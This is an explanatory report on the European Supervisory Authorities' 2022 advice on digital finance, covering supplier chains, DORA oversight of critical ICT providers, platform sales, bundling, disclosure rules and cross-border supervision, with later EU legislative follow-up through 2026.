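# The European Supervisory Authorities' 2022 advice on digital finance, platforms and BigTech

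## What the Commission asked and how the authorities answered

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) are three EU agencies for finance. The European Banking Authority (EBA) covers banks and payment firms, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) covers insurers and workplace pension funds, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covers investment firms, funds and exchanges. In February 2022 they published joint advice to the European Commission, the EU's executive, on whether EU financial rules still fit a sector that technology companies have changed. Those companies now run banks' computer systems, sell financial products through apps and sometimes own licensed financial firms. The advice, titled *Joint European Supervisory Authority response to the European Commission's February 2021 Call* (2022), runs to over a hundred pages and contains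 twelve recommendations.

None of the twelve is binding. The ESAs' founding regulations let them give opinions to the EU institutions, on request or on their own initiative, and require them to reach joint positions by consensus. Only the Commission can propose EU financial legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) then amend and adopt. ESMA warned in its *Call for evidence Digital Finance* (2021), a request for comments published while the work was under way, that the advice "will not prejudge the EC's decisions in any way".

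Prudential rules are meant to keep a financial firm solvent, for instance by making it hold capital against losses, while conduct rules govern how it treats its customers, for instance what it has to tell them before they sign. A firm licensed in one member state can serve customers in the others. The authority that licensed it is its home supervisor, and the authorities in the other countries where it has customers are host supervisors. EU legislation creates obligations, and guidelines from the ESAs explain to firms and national supervisors how to meet them. Guidelines cannot fill gaps in the legislation, so the ESAs concluded in 2019 that lawmakers would have to settle when a firm selling online is "established" in another country and when it is merely serving it from abroad.

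### The request

The advice goes back to the Digital Finance Strategy, which the Commission adopted on 24 September 2020. *European Commission asks ESAs for technical advice on digital finance* (2021), a post on the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, quotes the strategy's aim of making prudential and conduct rules "future proof for the new financial ecosystem". The Commission published draft laws with the strategy, including the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), on technology risk in finance, and a regulation on crypto-assets. In December 2020 it proposed two more laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, on online services in general. Draft laws therefore already covered many of the obvious issues when the Commission asked the ESAs for advice. ESMA described its own task as finding the remaining gaps, such as conduct risks, prudential risks and poor cooperation between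 authorities.

The Commission sent its call for advice on 2 February 2021. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *European Commission Calls for Advice on Digital Finance from European Supervisory Authorities* (2021), summarised it the same day. The joint part had three subjects:

- **Fragmented value chains**, meaning financial services whose steps several firms carry out, as when a bank rents computing from a cloud company. The Commission wanted to know about new developments and growing risks.
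- **Digital platforms** that give customers access to several financial services, often in bundles. Did the rules, or the way supervisors work, need changing?
- **Mixed-activity groups**, which combine financial and non-financial business under one parent company. They include BigTech, the very large technology companies with huge customer networks. Here the ESAs were to assess existing group supervision and look for new risks.

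The Commission put two further questions to the EBA alone. The first was about large-scale lending by companies outside financial supervision. The second was about how deposit guarantees apply to client funds held through the deposit-like services that some banks had begun to offer to firms that run electronic platforms. The EBA was to report on both separately, so the joint advice does not cover them, although lending is one way a technology group might enter finance.

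The ESAs had to deliver an interim report by 31 October 2021 and a final report by 31 January 2022. They delivered the final report on the day it was due. The Council of the EU's *Response from the European Supervisory Authorities (EIOPA, ESMA, EBA) to the European* (2022) includes the cover letter, which the heads of the three agencies signed that day and addressed to John Berrigan, then the Commission's director-general for financial services. The report was published on 7 February. The Commission had planned to propose any changes to the law by the middle of 2022.

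### The evidence

The ESAs knew less about these markets than the length of their advice suggests, at least on the securities side, where ESMA published the results of its inquiries in enough detail for readers to judge them.

ESMA began by surveying national supervisors in March 2021 and reported the results in *Digital finance related issues* (2022). Twenty-eight authorities replied, 25 of them from EU countries and the others from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. They answered on a "best efforts" basis because much of the survey concerned companies they do not supervise. Many left questions blank. Half could not say how common it was for firms in their country to outsource critical functions, and only three could give any figure for BigTech's market share. Thirteen said that value chains were changing, and 13 said they were not.

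Only two of the 28 authorities had identified a mixed-activity group that provided financial services through a subsidiary. Ten considered the existing rules adequate for these groups, five wanted them adapted and 13 gave no answer. ESMA allowed that such groups might hardly exist in securities markets, or that supervisors might be unable to see them. The answers on platforms make the second explanation at least plausible. Fourteen authorities said they had a good view of how firms they had licensed used digital platforms, but 20 said they lacked one for firms that came in from other countries without opening a branch.

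ESMA's public consultation ran from May to August 2021. ESMA asked 33 questions and received 32 responses, eight of them confidential. *Call for evidence on digital finance* (ESMA, 2022) summarises them. Thirty-two is a small number for such a wide subject, and the people who answer these consultations tend to have something at stake. ESMA also left out banking, payments, credit and insurance, because those belong to the other two agencies. But respondents saw BigTech growing in payments, and none expected it to push into Europe's traditional capital markets, so ESMA's questions covered the part of finance where there was least BigTech activity to find.

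The EBA surveyed national supervisors about the regulated business of BigTech companies in the EU and published a study of digital platforms in banking and payments in September 2021. EIOPA had consulted in 2020 on how the insurance value chain was breaking up, and in 2021 on blockchain and the sharing of insurance data. On 10 September 2021 the three ESAs presented their interim findings at an online workshop with more than 500 participants, who could also comment in writing afterwards. The workshop and written comments gave the industry a chance to object to the ESAs' conclusions but provided little data.

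The lack of data weakens some parts of the advice more than others. Anyone can check a gap the ESAs identify in a legal definition by reading the definition, but claims about the size or growth of a practice depend on figures that most national supervisors did not have.

### Where the industry agreed, and where it did not

Respondents to ESMA's consultation mostly agreed that value chains were fragmenting, that this had started long before the pandemic, and that it was not bad in itself, because a fund manager or a bank can buy specialist work that it would do less well itself. They worried about concentration, above all in cloud computing, and about customers who cannot tell which company they are dealing with. Almost all saw a risk of unfair competition between mixed-activity groups and firms that do only finance. Everyone who answered the question on cooperation wanted financial supervisors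 to work more closely with the authorities for data protection, competition and consumer protection.

The most common slogan among respondents was some version of "same business, same risk, same rules". FESE (2021), the federation of European stock exchanges, wanted it to guide the whole package of digital finance laws. Established firms that use the slogan are demanding that newcomers carry the same burdens as they do. Respondents complained that a large technology company can subsidise a financial service from its other business, knows far more about its customers than a bank does, and avoids the approval procedures a bank must complete before using a new supplier.

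Financial technology firms accepted the need for supervision but not that conclusion. According to ESMA, they asked for assessments in proportion to risk "rather than a rush to add FinTechs to existing regimes", and argued that bank-style oversight of non-banks protects incumbents and pushes all firms towards one business model. They also argued that the existing rules added to risk. Those rules reserved direct access to payment systems for banks, so a payment start-up had to rely on a commercial bank, possibly a competitor. The firms said that opening the systems to non-banks would leave fewer dependencies that could fail in a crisis. The two camps disagree about whether a payment start-up and a bank carry the "same risk" when they offer the same service, which the slogan does not resolve.

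Respondents disagreed about why market data was becoming more expensive. Several blamed the vendors that resell it at a mark-up, while the data vendors blamed exchanges and other original sources for raising their fees.

Respondents also disagreed about whether the law needed changing. Most thought EU rules failed to capture the risks of mixed-activity groups. A minority thought authorities should apply the existing rules properly instead, and one warned that if financial authorities started to supervise non-financial companies directly, it would be hard to say where they would stop. Among those who favoured reform, some wanted activity-based rules, which apply to a service whoever provides it. Others thought technology groups also needed entity-based rules, which apply to the company or group as a whole.

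### Technology neutrality

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) started from technology neutrality, which they define as holding similar activities to "the same or very similar standards", whatever the business model or technology. In practice, this can mean removing an existing bias from the rules as well as extending them to new entrants. For example, several EU laws require firms to give customers information on paper or another "durable medium" before they enter a contract. The ESAs found the existing definitions of "durable medium" too generic to keep up with how people now store information, and wanted one that would still work as devices change.

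Neutrality works well for deciding whether two services deserve the same treatment, but it is less useful when the risk comes from a combination of factors. A payment through a technology group's app may be the same activity as a payment through a specialist firm, yet the group also runs a marketplace, holds the customer's shopping history and depends on the same data centres for all of it. This was the argument for entity-based rules, and the ESAs leaned towards it in Recommendation 7, on the supervision of groups.

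### The recommendations

The ESAs addressed eight of the ten cross-sector recommendations to the Commission and two to themselves. The two recommendations on insurance mostly describe EIOPA's own plans.

| No. | For | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commission | Look at the whole chain of suppliers behind a financial service, including risks outside DORA |
| 2 | Commission | Adapt disclosure rules to screens, curb mis-selling of bundles and improve complaints handling |
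| 3 | Commission | Prevent financial exclusion and raise digital and financial literacy |
| 4 | Commission | Clarify when a digital service counts as cross-border |
| 5 | Commission | Strengthen supervisors' skills and resources |
| 6 | Commission | Promote a common approach to money-laundering risk in digital finance |
| 7 | Commission | Ensure that group-wide supervision covers mixed-activity groups |
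| 8 | Commission | Build structured cooperation between financial and other authorities |
| 9 | ESAs | Improve cooperation between home and host supervisors, and with non-EU authorities |
| 10 | ESAs | Monitor the use of social media in financial services |
| Insurance 1 | EIOPA | Examine which activities count as "directly related to insurance" |
| Insurance 2 | EIOPA | Keep watching peer-to-peer insurance, without special rules for now |

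Solvency II, the EU's prudential law for insurers, restricts them to insurance and closely related business, but it is not always clear whether a digital service qualifies. EIOPA proposed to study how member states decide which services qualify and perhaps to issue guidelines; it thought new legislation was probably unnecessary. It also found few peer-to-peer insurance schemes on the market, in which a group of people pool money to cover one another's losses, and existing law seemed to cover most of them. Artificial intelligence is a small part of the list. Under Recommendation 3, the ESAs suggest studying whether biased machine-learning models shut some people out of financial services.

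The ESAs called for "rapid action" in the press release that accompanied the advice, EBA's *The ESAs recommend actions to ensure the EU's regulatory and supervisory framework* (2022). The recommendations are much more tentative, and their most common verbs are "consider" and "assess". Recommendation 1 is to check, once DORA applies, which important suppliers it has left out. Recommendation 4 repeats a request the ESAs made in 2019. The Commission had also asked how to supervise mixed-activity groups, and in Recommendation 7 the ESAs replied, in part, that the Commission should require them to study the question.

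The Commission was reviewing the directive on the distance marketing of financial services, a 2002 law that governs what sellers must disclose to customers they never meet. The ESAs took no position on whether it should be revised or repealed. They said they had not had time to work out an answer, or to go through the disclosure rules in each sector's own legislation.

The advice is more specific in a few places where the agencies had done the groundwork. They want to ban pre-ticked boxes that sign customers up for an extra product, and to require customers to scroll to the end of the information before they can conclude a contract online. They also supply replacement wording for one definition in insurance law.

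The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) also had a decent reason to be cautious about mixed-activity groups. The EU had previously applied banking rules to investment firms, found that they fitted badly and written a separate framework. The ESAs cite that experience as a reason to analyse the risks of mixed-activity groups before imposing bank-style rules on them. Only two national supervisors in ESMA's survey could identify such a group, so a detailed rule would have been partly guesswork. But this caution left the Commission in an awkward position, because it wanted proposals by mid-2022 and the ESAs had recommended further research on groups.

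## Financial services that depend on outside technology providers

EU law has long regulated outsourcing, one of the ways financial firms buy services from other companies. Solvency II defines it as an arrangement in which a supplier performs a process, service or activity that the insurer would otherwise perform itself. The EBA's 2019 guidelines for banks use much the same definition. An insurer that outsources stays fully responsible for the work and must notify its national supervisor before outsourcing anything critical or important.

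A fragmented value chain can include companies outside financial supervision, and the European Supervisory Authorities saw chains emerging that technology companies had started and controlled. Besides outsourcing, a firm can build a chain by entering a partnership or joint venture, or by buying data it could not produce itself. No general duty to notify supervisors applied to these other forms of cooperation. A supervisor could therefore inspect a bank that provided a whole service itself, but not a competitor that assembled the same service from suppliers.

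### One loan and its suppliers

In early 2022, when the ESAs completed their advice, a bank offering loans through its app might have rented its computing from a cloud company, hired a specialist to check customers' identities, bought data about their finances and run a scoring model built by a software firm.

The rules covered cloud hosting best. All three ESAs had issued guidelines on it, so a supervisor could read a bank's contract and ask how the bank would cope with an outage. Supervisors found it much harder to learn how many other firms relied on the same cloud company. EIOPA said that nobody, at national or European level, could do that kind of analysis for the insurance sector.

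The identity specialist compares a photograph of the customer's passport with a live picture of their face and sends the bank a result. The supervisor can find that result in the bank's files and ask how the bank checks the specialist's work. But the specialist may hold the underlying evidence and may not be subject to money-laundering law.

The data can come from commercial vendors or, if the customer agrees, from the customer's accounts at other banks. EU payments law requires those banks to give authorised firms access. The supervisor can ask the lender what data it uses but often has no authority over the vendor. The accuracy of outside data also varies greatly. The ESAs found that banks still relied mainly on their own records, perhaps because they doubted the reliability of sources such as social media.

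The supervisor can demand the bank's documentation and test results for the scoring model, and can hold the bank responsible for bad lending. But if the software firm keeps the model's design secret, the bank itself may be unable to explain why the model rejected a particular applicant.

### Shared suppliers and DORA

Recommendation 1 is based on the fact that many financial firms use the same few technology suppliers. Worldwide spending on public cloud services rose from EUR 128 billion in 2017 to EUR 349 billion in 2021, and a handful of companies dominate the market. If one of them fails, banks, insurers and funds can all lose service on the same day. Careful purchasing by each firm does not prevent this, because if every firm sensibly chooses the most reliable supplier, the whole sector depends on it. Large suppliers can also dictate contract terms, which weakens the outsourcing rules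 because those rules rely on financial firms to negotiate safeguards.

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage the risks of information and communications technology (ICT), report serious incidents, test their systems and keep a register of their ICT contracts. It also gives the ESAs direct oversight of critical ICT providers, which much of the sector depends on.

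The registers give supervisors the market-wide view they lacked in 2022. The ESAs first collected the registers, then used them to choose which providers to designate as critical (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). DORA sets four criteria for this choice (Morgan Lewis, *DORA*, 2025): how much damage a provider's failure would do, how important its financial customers are, whether they use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

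The ESAs published the first list, which names 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. According to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, three belong to BigTech groups: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Apple and Meta are not on the list. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also names Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. The rest include data centre operators and specialist financial technology firms.

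One of the three ESAs acts as lead overseer for each company. It can demand information, carry out inspections, make recommendations, and penalize a company that refuses to cooperate with its inquiries. It cannot force the company to follow a recommendation, but if the company refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service. Such an order would be difficult to carry out if the company provides cloud hosting for a large part of the banking system.

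The ESAs welcomed DORA but expected it to leave gaps. DORA deals with technology risk, so it does not settle which company must answer a customer's complaint, or whether a supplier gains an unfair advantage from the data it handles. Some important suppliers might also fall outside direct oversight because their service is not an ICT service or because they do not qualify as critical. In Recommendation 1, the ESAs ask the Commission to consider similar oversight for any such suppliers it finds.

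### Three possible gaps

The first example concerns derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. EU law requires firms to report their derivatives trades and securities loans to central databases that supervisors use to monitor risk. Many smaller firms pay a specialist to file the reports. National authorities supervise the firms but largely not the specialists, even though one specialist's mistake can cause errors in all its clients' reports. ESMA found that specialists applying the rules incorrectly had caused a substantial share of the errors in the data. It had seen the same problem earlier with companies that report other securities trades, and the ESAs suggested extending the existing organisational requirements for data-reporting firms to the specialists.

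Outsourced reporting to supervisors shows the limits of DORA, even if the reporting service counts as ICT. A specialist provider can send supervisors the wrong numbers even when its computers are secure and never go down.

Post-trade services cover what happens after two parties agree a trade, such as confirming its terms or calling for collateral. One of them, compression, removes contracts that cancel out. Suppose bank A owes a series of payments to bank B, B owes the same series to bank C, and C owes it to A. If all three end their contracts together, nobody's overall position changes and three fewer contracts can go wrong. A bank cannot do this alone because it cannot see the others' contracts. The ESAs therefore doubted that compression met the definition of outsourcing, because the bank has not handed over a task it would otherwise perform.

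The European Supervisory Authorities put the volume of risk-reduction work by one provider, TriOptima, at about EUR 1,500 trillion, more than all off-exchange derivatives outstanding worldwide. The advice gives no period for this figure, and such volumes normally count the face value of contracts, which is far more than anyone could lose on them. A better reason for concern is that each part of this market has only a few providers, and often one clearly dominates. Financial law typically did not regulate them for this work, although their algorithms determine which contracts are eliminated.

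Insurance intermediaries are the brokers and agents who sell policies, and selling insurance had been one of the main ways for technology companies to enter the sector. The Insurance Distribution Directive, which governs intermediaries, had no explicit rules on outsourcing. An insurer that lets a broker settle claims on its behalf must treat the broker as an outsourcing supplier, but the directive did not make clear who was responsible when the broker passed work on to someone else. EIOPA wanted the directive to include general outsourcing principles. DORA fills part of this gap for large intermediaries' technology, but exempts small and medium-sized intermediaries.

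For insurance, EIOPA also asked that firms keep organised records of suppliers outside DORA, and that supervisors be able to demand a special report on an insurer's dealings with an outside company on which it heavily depends. Insurance groups already report transactions between their own companies, and EIOPA wanted as much information about outside suppliers that are equally important. It also raised the possibility of letting supervisors address recommendations directly to suppliers that DORA does not cover.

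### Models that set prices and decide on loans

In 2018, 31% of the European motor and health insurers in an EIOPA survey used machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, and another 24% were testing it. The ESAs repeated those figures in 2022, when they were four years old. According to EIOPA's 2024 report on digitalisation, 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers used AI. The two surveys measured different things, so comparing them gives only a rough guide to growth.

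Many firms build such models themselves, while others buy the tools or the data. The ESAs were worried about discrimination through proxies, meaning data that stand in for a characteristic the firm may not use. Card records, for example, can show that a customer buys certain pharmaceutical products, which can reveal the customer's sex. A model can therefore infer sex even if the firm removes it from the data.

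Another worry was pricing by willingness to pay. An insurer can estimate how likely customers are to look elsewhere when their policies come up for renewal, and charge more to those who will probably stay. Two drivers with the same risk and cost to serve then pay different prices. More detailed data can also help some high-risk customers get affordable cover, because insurers can assess them more precisely. But that precision also lets insurers exclude the most expensive risks, such as homes in areas that often flood.

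The ESAs warned that complex models are difficult for customers and supervisors to examine, and that ordinary supervisory methods may not suit heavily customised ones. They proposed modest remedies, mainly more research into bias and more technical expertise for supervisors.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes much further. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Systems that price motor insurance are not on the list. Developers of high-risk systems have to examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. These duties apply directly to outside software firms, which financial supervisors in 2022 could usually oversee only through the banks that used them. The Act also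 generally makes financial supervisors responsible for checking the high-risk systems that financial firms use.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date for credit scoring and insurance to 2 December 2027. One reason was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Clancy reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) that banks were glad of the extra time. The delay did not cover chatbots, and since August 2026 banks have had to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot.

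### Money-laundering checks split between firms

Banks have to verify their customers' identities and watch for unusual transactions to prevent money laundering. This becomes harder when several companies share the work. An identity specialist sees the customer's passport, a payment firm sees the transfers, and the bank sees the account it holds. No company has all the information, and each part may look harmless on its own.

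The EBA had found that firms often relied on others for these checks without knowing what safeguards they needed. Some firms could not connect their suppliers' information to their own systems. In other cases, suppliers withheld information because they misunderstood data protection law or because the law was unclear. Recommendation 6 therefore asked the Commission to clarify how data protection law applies to these checks, and to have the EU's planned Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) write guidelines on outsourcing them. The ESAs also offered to review what worked in practice, to give supervisors something to use before AMLA existed.

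The ESAs also identified a more specific gap in the rules for crowdfunding platforms, on which many people each put a small amount into a project or a loan. A 2020 EU regulation created a licence for platforms that fund businesses and required some checks on the people raising money, but it did not bring the platforms under general anti-money-laundering law. The Commission's 2021 proposal for new anti-money-laundering rules covered crowdfunding platforms only if they fell outside the 2020 regulation. Platforms with an EU licence would have had lighter duties than those without one, so the ESAs saw a risk of regulatory arbitrage.

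Lawmakers did what the ESAs wanted on this point. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation covers licensed crowdfunding platforms and other crowdfunding intermediaries, and will apply from July 2027. It also prohibits firms from outsourcing some decisions, such as whether to accept a customer. In 2026, AMLA finalised three sets of technical standards on the measures firms must take.

### Is DORA enough?

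There is a reasonable case that the existing rules on technology providers are sufficient. The draft that the ESAs examined defined ICT services broadly enough to include data processing, reporting and decision support, and few financial services now work without any of these. Financial firms remain responsible for what their suppliers do, and the suppliers whose failure would do the most damage are under direct oversight. Further rules would require firms to renegotiate more contracts and fill in more registers.

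The industry raised this objection when the EBA consulted in 2025 on new guidelines for suppliers outside DORA. According to DLA Piper (2026), respondents warned against extending the rules too far and asked for a clearer line between ICT and other services. PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements* called that separation practically unmanageable because most modern services are partly digital, and complained that nearly all the EBA's examples of non-ICT services were hybrids. This criticism of the boundary is fair, but the derivatives reports make clear that DORA does not deal with every risk on the ICT side. Biased credit scoring is another such risk, because a model can be secure and always available yet consistently misjudge the same group of people.

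On 18 September 2026 the EBA published final guidelines to replace those of 2019. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) describes them. They cover non-ICT services from outside suppliers whether or not the work counts as outsourcing, a distinction that had left many arrangements out of view. Firms must check a supplier before signing and monitor it afterwards, and if it supports a critical function they must also plan how to leave. They must record these contracts and the ones that DORA covers in a single register. The guidelines exclude market information services, global payment networks and services of little importance. The EBA has not yet set a starting date, and firms will have two years to bring existing contracts for critical functions into line.

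This addresses much of Recommendation 1 for banks, payment firms and some investment firms. The guidelines do not apply to insurers, and they give no authority direct power over a supplier. The European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies* (2026) announced the autumn 2026 risk update, in which the three agencies still listed dependence on outside providers among the main vulnerabilities of the EU financial system. That is weak evidence against DORA's effectiveness, since the first critical providers had been under oversight for less than a year.

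## Financial services sold through digital platforms

A digital platform deals with customers directly and may be the only company they think they are dealing with, whereas they rarely notice the cloud hosts and data vendors that work behind a bank or insurer. The European Supervisory Authorities define a platform as a digital channel through which financial firms market products to customers or conclude contracts with them, directly or through an intermediary, licensed or not. They exclude infrastructure that a financial firm has developed solely for its own benefit, so a bank's app for its own accounts is not a platform. The same app probably becomes one if the bank lets an outside insurer sell travel cover in it.

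### Five types of platform

The ESAs separate platforms by four features: who runs the platform, how many financial firms use it, what it sells, and whether customers can conclude a contract there or only see what is on offer. A platform may sell one financial product, several, or a mix of financial and other products. The ESAs also take five types from the EBA's 2021 study, which they call indicative because many platforms have features of more than one type.

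| Type | Usual operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison site | Financial or non-financial company | A site that ranks banks' savings rates |
| Platform run by a financial firm | Bank, broker or insurer | An online bank's app that also sells other companies' travel services |
| Platform with finance as a side service | Non-financial company | A car sales site that offers loans and insurance |
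| Ecosystem marketplace | In the EU, usually a non-financial company | A housing or health marketplace where many financial and other firms sell |
| Enabler | Large technology company | Apple Pay or Google Pay |

Enablers fit this list better than the definition, because customers who add a bank card to Apple Pay already have a contract with the bank, and the phone only gives them a new way to pay. Wholesale platforms that distribute investment funds to banks and advisers are also hard to fit to the definition, since they do not deal with the final investor or market the funds. But they are large, with EUR 2.8 trillion of assets at the end of 2020, and one of them had 61% of the market.

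Whether a comparison site needs a licence can depend on how it handles the sale. Suppose two sites list the same ten travel insurance policies. One sends customers to the insurer's website through a link and collects a fee. The other takes their details and payment and completes the sale. Both are platforms, because marketing alone meets the definition. The site that completes the sale acts as a regulated intermediary. The one that redirects customers may not need a licence, but this is uncertain because insurance law also covers comparison sites on which a customer can conclude a contract "indirectly". A link that carries the customer's answers over to the insurer's payment page might be enough to bring the site under that law.

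### A traveller buys insurance

A woman in Portugal books a flight and a hotel on a Dutch company's website. Before she pays, the site offers her travel insurance from an Irish insurer, and she accepts. Her insurance contract is with the Irish insurer, though she may think she has bought everything from the booking site.

If an insurer rejects a claim on a policy bought through a booking site, the customer has to complain to the insurer. If the sales page misled her about the cover, the booking site, the insurer that supplied the text, or both may be at fault. In Recommendation 2, the ESAs wanted the companies involved to state permanently and prominently on the platform which of them handles which complaints. They also wanted customers to be able to complain in the language of their country of residence or in another agreed language.

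Three supervisors could be involved. The Irish one checks that the insurer can pay its claims. The Dutch one supervises the booking site if the site has to register as an insurance intermediary. The Portuguese one, as the host supervisor, can enforce certain local consumer protection rules and is the authority the customer is most likely to contact.

However, the Dutch supervisor may have little involvement in the case. The Insurance Distribution Directive exempts companies that sell small amounts of insurance alongside a trip. For a trip of up to three months, the exemption applies if the premium is no more than EUR 200 per person. The insurer must ensure that the customer receives basic information about the policy and how to complain. The exemption spares travel companies a burden that would be heavy for such a small product, but it also means that the booking site does not have to be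 registered with any insurance supervisor.

### Add-ons and pre-ticked boxes

The ESAs distinguish tying from bundling. In a bundle, the customer can buy each product separately from the same firm. In a tied package, at least one product is not available separately. Under these definitions, a travel site's package is tied if the site sells insurance only to people who book a trip, even if they can refuse the insurance. Tying is more harmful when customers cannot book the trip without the insurance. EU insurance law already prevents this by requiring the seller to offer the trip on its own.

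The freedom to refuse insurance is less useful to customers if the website has already ticked the box for it. In a 2012 case about the travel site ebookers.com, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a site selling flights may add cancellation insurance only if the customer actively chooses it, even when a separate company provides the cover.

The ESAs largely got the ban they wanted on pre-ticked boxes across financial services. The directive that replaced the distance-marketing law in 2023 extended an existing consumer rule to financial contracts concluded at a distance. Under that rule, customers can reclaim an extra payment if the seller inferred their consent from a default option. The new Consumer Credit Directive goes further by banning pre-ticked boxes outright for products sold with a loan. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026.

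The ESAs also suggested a deferred sale, mainly for insurance. The seller of the main product would have to wait some days or weeks before selling the add-on, giving the customer time to compare. This would suit an extended phone warranty better than travel cancellation cover, because the traveller could fall ill during the wait and be uninsured. The ESAs accepted that some add-ons belong with the main purchase. Lawmakers have not adopted a general deferral. The closest rule is in the Consumer Credit Directive, which gives borrowers at least three days to compare insurance offers linked to their loan, unless they ask to buy sooner.

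The ESAs had wanted one set of rules on selling products together since at least 2016. That year they gave up most of a joint project on guidelines because the underlying banking, insurance and investment laws were inconsistent, and they asked the Commission to align those laws. They repeated the request in 2022. Newer laws have improved some of the rules, but banks, insurers and brokers still follow different ones.

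### What customers see before they buy

Recommendation 2 also concerns disclosure. Much of the 2002 distance-marketing law predated smartphones, and the ESAs thought that long documents behind a link were of little use to someone buying on a small screen. They proposed "layered" information, where the customer sees the essential facts immediately and can open further detail. They also wanted firms to test their screens on real customers and make withdrawing from a contract no harder than signing it.

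The European Supervisory Authorities' (ESAs') proposal to make customers scroll to the end of the text before buying is one of their weaker ones, because customers can scroll without reading. Their advice on testing is better, and they asked the Commission to follow it too by testing new disclosure rules on consumers before the legislation is final.

The ESAs had no time to review disclosure rules sector by sector, so they concentrated on the general law on distance marketing. This limited what their proposals could achieve, because that law is a safety net for products without disclosure rules of their own, and investments, mortgages and most insurance already have such rules. The ESAs expected to cover some of those sectors in separate advice on retail investment.

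The 2023 directive repealed the 2002 law and moved its subject matter into the general Consumer Rights Directive. It has applied since 19 June 2026. Several of its rules resemble what the ESAs proposed:

- Firms may layer the information they give online, as long as the customer can also save and print it as a single document.
- A customer who has a right of withdrawal must be able to use it through a clearly labelled function on the website or app.
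- If a firm gives the information less than a day before the customer is bound, it must send a reminder of the right of withdrawal afterwards.
- Customers who deal with a chatbot or an automated adviser can ask for a human being before they sign.

The directive also restricts website designs that push customers towards a choice, for instance by making one option more prominent. It does not require scrolling, and it leaves the definition of "durable medium" about as general as it was when the ESAs gave their advice. The withdrawal function does not help the traveller either, because the right of withdrawal excludes travel insurance that lasts less than a month.

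### People whom digital finance leaves out

Better screen design does not help people who cannot use digital services. Some banks had begun to require a smartphone for everyday transactions, and some customers struggled with the two-step security checks for online accounts. The ESAs also cited research finding that women were less likely than men to use financial technology. In Recommendation 3, they therefore called for more financial and digital education, for research into who is being excluded and why, including exclusion caused by biased models, and for services to remain available by non-digital means.

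Most of the follow-up has been on education. The Commission and the OECD published a framework of financial skills for adults in January 2022, just before the ESAs delivered their advice, and one for children and young people in 2023. The Commission adopted a financial literacy strategy in September 2025. Education is the easiest part of the recommendation to accept because it costs firms little, but the ESAs warned that it works slowly and complements supervision. It also does not help customers who have difficulty because of a disability or the lack of a suitable phone.

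Other laws do more for those customers. The European Accessibility Act has required new consumer banking services to be accessible to people with disabilities since June 2025. Lawmakers adopted the act in 2019, so it was not a response to the ESAs' 2022 advice. The EU has no general right to be served at a counter or by telephone.

### Serving customers across a border

A licensed financial firm can provide services in another member state from home, or it can establish itself there, for instance by opening a branch. Its choice affects who supervises its conduct. If the Dutch booking site were a registered intermediary with a branch in Portugal, the Portuguese supervisor would check how the branch treated its customers. If the site had no establishment there, the Dutch supervisor would have the main responsibility, and the Portuguese supervisor would normally have to raise any concerns with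 it first.

Under the working test used by EIOPA and the national supervisors, an insurance intermediary provides services across a border if it intends to sell a customer in another member state insurance for a risk located outside the intermediary's home country. A general website in the seller's own language does not show that intention if it is not aimed at foreign customers and they cannot buy a policy on it. A Dutch site with a Portuguese version and a payment page almost certainly shows an intention to sell across the border.

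The test is less helpful for deciding when a firm that serves a country has become established there. The booking company, for example, might have no branch in Portugal but employ an affiliate there to run its advertising and answer customers' questions. A firm can also serve a country from abroad and through an establishment there at the same time. The European Supervisory Authorities reported that supervisors could argue over such cases at length without agreeing, while customers were unsure which country's consumer protection rules applied.

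In Recommendation 4, the European Supervisory Authorities asked the Commission for guidance on when a digital service counts as cross-border, and whether it then falls under the freedom to provide services or the right of establishment. The Commission's general guidance dates from 1997 for banking and 2000 for insurance. The Commission does not appear to have updated it for digital services since the request, so this is probably the clearest case of a proposal it did not take up.

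Even with a clear rule, supervisors would not know how a firm reaches its customers. Before serving customers abroad, a firm has to notify its home supervisor, which informs the host country's supervisor. Firms often notify for the whole EU at once, whether or not they have customers in each country, and the notification typically does not mention whether they use a platform. Recommendation 9, addressed to the ESAs themselves, was to consider asking for more detail in these notifications, to discuss practical cases with national supervisors and to update agreements with authorities outside the EU. ESMA also wanted host supervisors to be able to act more effectively against firms based abroad that break the rules.

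In banking, the EBA (2021) had already warned in its study of platforms that supervisors were struggling to monitor the new dependencies between financial and non-financial firms. According to Dudkowiak's *Upcoming changes in the use of digital platforms in the payments sector*, the EBA planned to help them develop common questionnaires in 2022. In investment, the Commission's 2023 proposals on retail investors would require firms to report each year on their clients in other member states. Unlike a notification, these reports would show where firms actually do business.

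In Recommendation 5, the ESAs asked the Commission to help strengthen supervisors' skills and resources. The main result was the EU Supervisory Digital Finance Academy, which opened in October 2022 to train staff from national authorities and the ESAs. However, the ESAs already knew the academy was coming when they wrote their advice, so it is hard to credit the advice with its creation. The academy also does not fund additional staff, which remains largely up to national authorities.

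### A bank's product under another brand

The traveller's documents named the Irish insurer, but she would have been even less likely to notice it if the policy had carried only the booking site's brand. In banking and payments, selling a provider's product under the seller's own brand is called white labelling, or sometimes "banking as a service". EBA's *White labelling of financial services and products in the EU* (2025) gives the example of a shopping mall that offers its own branded payment card, issued by a bank.

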